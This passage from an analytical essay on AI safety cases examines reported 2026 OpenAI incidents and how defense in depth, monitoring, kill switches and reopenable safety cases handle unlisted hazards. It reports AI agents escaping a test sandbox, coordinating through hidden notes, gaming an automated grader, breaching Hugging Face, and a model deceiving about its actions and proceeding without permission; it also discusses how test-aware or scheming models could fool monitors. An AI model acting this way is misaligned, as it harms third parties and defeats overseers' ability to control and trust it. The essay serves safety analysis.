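More admissions followed, including one that an AI model had hacked an Australian government website. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions this hack but doesn't give its date or scale. Classifying it would require knowing what job the agent had and which safeguard should have stopped it. ITPro also reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". This is an allegation, and the 80 incidents may differ greatly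 in seriousness. If detailed accounts of them became public, researchers could count how many an older hazard list would have covered.

The easiest incident to classify happened on 20 September, when an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. After July, OpenAI certainly had this kind of hazard on its list and had tightened its network controls, but one of them failed. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

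### Safety tests as a source of hazard

OpenAI's published rules were mostly about releasing models. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with High capability, but requires them during development only if the model reaches Critical. The *Frontier Governance Framework* came out on 28 May 2026, two days after agents in OpenAI's research environment had gained unauthorised internet access. It covers released models and, in some cases, internal models that might get around oversight. The model behind most of the July attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

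OpenAI's engineers isolated the cyber test because they knew it needed containment. But they seem to have thought of it more as a place where a dangerous model might show what it could do than as something that could make a model dangerous. The test gave a very capable model tasks it perhaps couldn't solve, plenty of time and fewer safeguards than a customer's version would have. OpenAI later measured how readily its models attacked surrounding systems during the test. Using the instructions and software from its ordinary products could reduce this more than a hundredfold, so in this respect the safety test was far more dangerous than the product.

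Anthropic's three breaches also happened during tests, and its classifier gap was on contractors' testing platforms. Developers can't solve the problem by leaving every safeguard on, because then they wouldn't learn what a model could do for someone who removed the safeguards. They could instead treat each dangerous test as a system with its own hazard analysis. A HAZOP team that applied the guide word "no" to "the agent finds the solution" would soon ask what a persistent agent does when no solution exists. (This is easy to see now, of course.)

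### OpenAI's safeguards at each stage

In November, OpenAI described its protection as "defense in depth", the approach that nuclear regulators take. Its layers are alignment, sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment), blocking safeguards (filters that stop dangerous requests or answers) and monitoring. The company applies these layers across research, use by its own staff, and release to the public.

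How much each layer matters depends on the stage. During research, OpenAI depends heavily on containment. IT之家 reports that the environments where OpenAI trains frontier models no longer have access to the live internet and sit behind several separate barriers. Once staff start using a model in their work, they may give it access to the wider internet, company messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then has to rely more on the model's alignment and on monitoring, so a hazard that defeats both is more serious than it would be during research.

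#### Limited access

Removing access is the layer that depends least on a list of hazards, as in the example of RobotCorp's unconnected computer. But the July agents, which also had no direct internet connection, could reach a shared internal service that had one, so their environment was less isolated than its designers thought.

A developer that relies on isolation needs a complete list of what the model can reach, directly or indirectly. This is still a completeness claim, but engineers can check it by inspection. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September OpenAI proposed using partly trained models to attack its own environments and find the gaps, and testing every service a model could reach.

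#### Staged release

A developer that releases a model in stages hopes to see its problems while few people are exposed to them. This worked for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in the autumn of 2026. Internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it sometimes pressed on without asking for permission. OpenAI cancelled the release. (The account comes from thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quoting the *Wall Street Journal*.)

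However, some hazards don't appear at small scale. If OpenAI had first run its July test with five agents, the agents might never have found one another's notes. A cautious early stage can also give false reassurance if it differs from the next stage in more than size, for example because the model can't yet access real company systems.

#### Monitoring

OpenAI's monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at each step of its output and passes anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), an alert should go out within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the concern looks like a serious security violation and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the work. The monitoring adds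 an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

OpenAI has also built a central switch called Control Room. A model's software has to get permission from Control Room before the model produces an answer, so refusing permission stops the model. Stopping a model takes at most 35 seconds, according to The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. If Control Room itself breaks down, it blocks every model that depends on it. This is a sensible default because the models stop without anyone first having to work out why Control Room failed.

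OpenAI tested the monitoring by replaying the records of the July attack. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But OpenAI had expanded the system after the attack, so this was not a held-out test. The September incident is better evidence. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But it also involved a model getting onto the internet from a closed environment, so it provides little evidence of how well the system would detect an unfamiliar kind of hazard.

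### Safety cases that people can reopen

If developers expect to discover new hazards, they also need a way to change a safety case after approving it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that safety cases for AI should be "discovery-driven". In older industries, engineers design a system to a specification, analyse its hazards and mostly leave the safety case alone until the design changes. AI developers find out what a model can do only after training it, so every round of testing may change both what the safety case has to cover and how well the evidence supports it.

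Lee and colleagues imagine three connected tools for this. One helps developers update the case whenever they have new test or monitoring results. Another lets a regulator or other outside body check the case for consistency, completeness and reliable evidence. The third stores approved versions, so that reviewers can see what changed. This record would help reviewers judge completeness, because they could count the hazards each version had missed. But a tool can't detect a hazard that everyone has missed, and frequent automatic updates could leave a case that nobody has read in full.

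Companies that build products on another company's model face a related problem. Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier may change the model without notice. The product's safety case would then describe a system that no longer exists, and its owner might not know that it needs updating.

#### Conditions and expiry dates

A plan to update a safety case is useful only if something makes people carry it out. Developers can specify in advance which events reopen the case, such as an agent obtaining access that nobody gave it. The important choice is the default response to such an event. On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in the research environment. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and decided they didn't need to stop the test. If the rule had been that the test stops whenever an agent leaves its assigned environment, they would have needed a reason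 to continue.

OpenAI's September proposal moves in this direction. It would require developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior people would review these documents, each with a veto. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically. The executives responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

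The Indian Express adds that developers would track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and would block further work above set thresholds. This condition is useful because a model that recognises tests makes many other results less trustworthy. But the guidelines don't cover internal or public use of a finished model, so they wouldn't by themselves reopen a case when customers discover a new problem. thezvi doubts the proposal would be enough but thinks fully implementing it would be a huge improvement on current practice.

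According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman later proposed a much broader condition. Companies would have to show they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed limit on capability. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that this measure misses some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning.

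A safety case that reopened only at a new level of perplexity might also have missed the July hazard. The main model in the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, an existing model. It differed in its training in persistence and teamwork, which need not make a model much better at predicting text.

An expiry date removes the need to choose the right condition. The safety case lapses after a few months even if nothing seems wrong, and the developer has to search for hazards again. The drawback is that the date is unrelated to when danger arises. OpenAI's first recorded sign of agents leaving messages came on 12 May, and the attack on Hugging Face began two months later, so a case renewed every three months could easily have remained in force throughout.

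### Warning, detection and recovery

These designs support an argument that doesn't require a complete list:

1. An unlisted hazard gives some warning before it causes severe harm.
2. Monitoring picks up the warning, and someone understands it and acts in time.
3. Whatever harm has happened by then is small or reversible.
4. So the developer can deal with major hazards that are missing from its list.

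The July attack fits the first premise well. Agents got unauthorised internet access by 26 May, more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. They also wrote openly in their reasoning about their attempts to fool the automated grader, and OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to deceive people.

A scheming model, by contrast, would have a reason to wait until it could succeed on its first attempt if it expected people to shut it down at the first sign of trouble. Some unlisted hazards give plenty of warning, as in July, but those that give none are harder to study because there is nothing to observe until the harm occurs.

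The second premise held up much less well. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and getting onto the internet. The alert on 27 June led to an investigation but no shutdown. On 5 July, staff responding to another alert found that agents had taken over a shared service. The staff took it offline, repaired it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders of that response didn't know how much the messages mattered, and by the next day agents had found another way to communicate. OpenAI next noticed something wrong on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as showing that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

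Monitoring had produced warnings, but people didn't understand them. This is another form of the completeness problem, because staff compare alerts with the hazards they know about. They see an overloaded service as a reliability problem, and a compromised one as a security problem that ends with the repair. If nobody has thought of agents in separate tests working together, staff will probably mistake an alert about it for something more familiar.

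Better monitoring helps, as the quick response in September shows. But OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, InfoCom reports, so it may not keep up. Outsiders who don't share the staff's assumptions may also interpret warnings better. OpenAI has given four organisations access to its internal systems, including models, code and monitoring, according to ITPro. One of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.

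The third premise was mostly true in July. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, and OpenAI could rebuild its compromised machines. But neither company could be sure it could recall every copy of the private data that had appeared in public.

#### An irreversible harm

Now suppose that, through a pathway nobody had listed, an agent working for a company's research staff posts a file online that would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The response then goes as well as it did in September. The system raises an alert after 15 minutes, someone starts reading it three minutes later and immediately decides to stop the agent, and the agent stops within 35 seconds. By then the file has been public for almost 19 minutes, and strangers may have copied it.

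There could still be some warning of such a harm later, because building a weapon takes time. But the person building it would be working outside the company's monitoring. The company would have lost the ability to correct its mistake even though every part of its response worked.

OpenAI's framework tracks only risks of instantaneous or irreversible harm, and detecting a problem and responding to it works worst for these risks. The company therefore has to prevent the harm in advance, either by listing the pathway or by limiting access so broadly that the pathway is closed even if it isn't listed.

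A delay can sometimes turn an irreversible step into a reversible one. If the company had waited an hour before releasing anything its agents tried to publish, the reviewer in the example would have had time to delete the file. The delay would also work for pathways that nobody had listed, provided they went through publication. It would make the agents slower and more annoying to use, and it wouldn't help if the agent sent the file by a route that had no delay.

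### Layers that fail for the same reason

Layers look very strong if they fail independently. Suppose an unlisted hazard has to get past three safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. All three fail together only one time in a thousand. But if there is also a 1 in 50 chance that some shared cause disables all of them, the chance of total failure is:

*0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021*

This is about 1 in 48. A fourth safeguard of the same quality, also exposed to the shared cause, would improve it only to about 1 in 50. To do much better, the developer has to find the shared cause or add a safeguard that the cause doesn't affect.

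The July attack had a shared cause of this kind. OpenAI's products have filters against dangerous cyber requests, instructions that tell a model to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI thinks these would have detected or prevented much of what happened. All three were missing from the test because OpenAI wanted to see what its models could do without them. Counting the layers of protection in OpenAI's products would therefore have overstated the number in place during the test.

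OpenAI's technical report now calls for "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls", and the company has separated the network barriers around each run from those around the wider system. One software flaw is therefore less likely to defeat both, but the four layers in the November account are still not fully independent. The monitors are themselves AI models, so they may share blind spots with the models they watch. If a model can tell when it is being tested, it could also pass its alignment tests and behave well whenever developers check the monitoring, which would make both layers seem stronger than they are.

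A developer can test for some shared causes of failure by switching off each layer, then each pair of layers, in a safe environment and checking whether the others still work. This would reveal, for example, that two alarms depend on the same logs, but it would miss causes that the safe environment lacks, such as a manager under pressure to finish a training run who approves an exception to all the layers at once.
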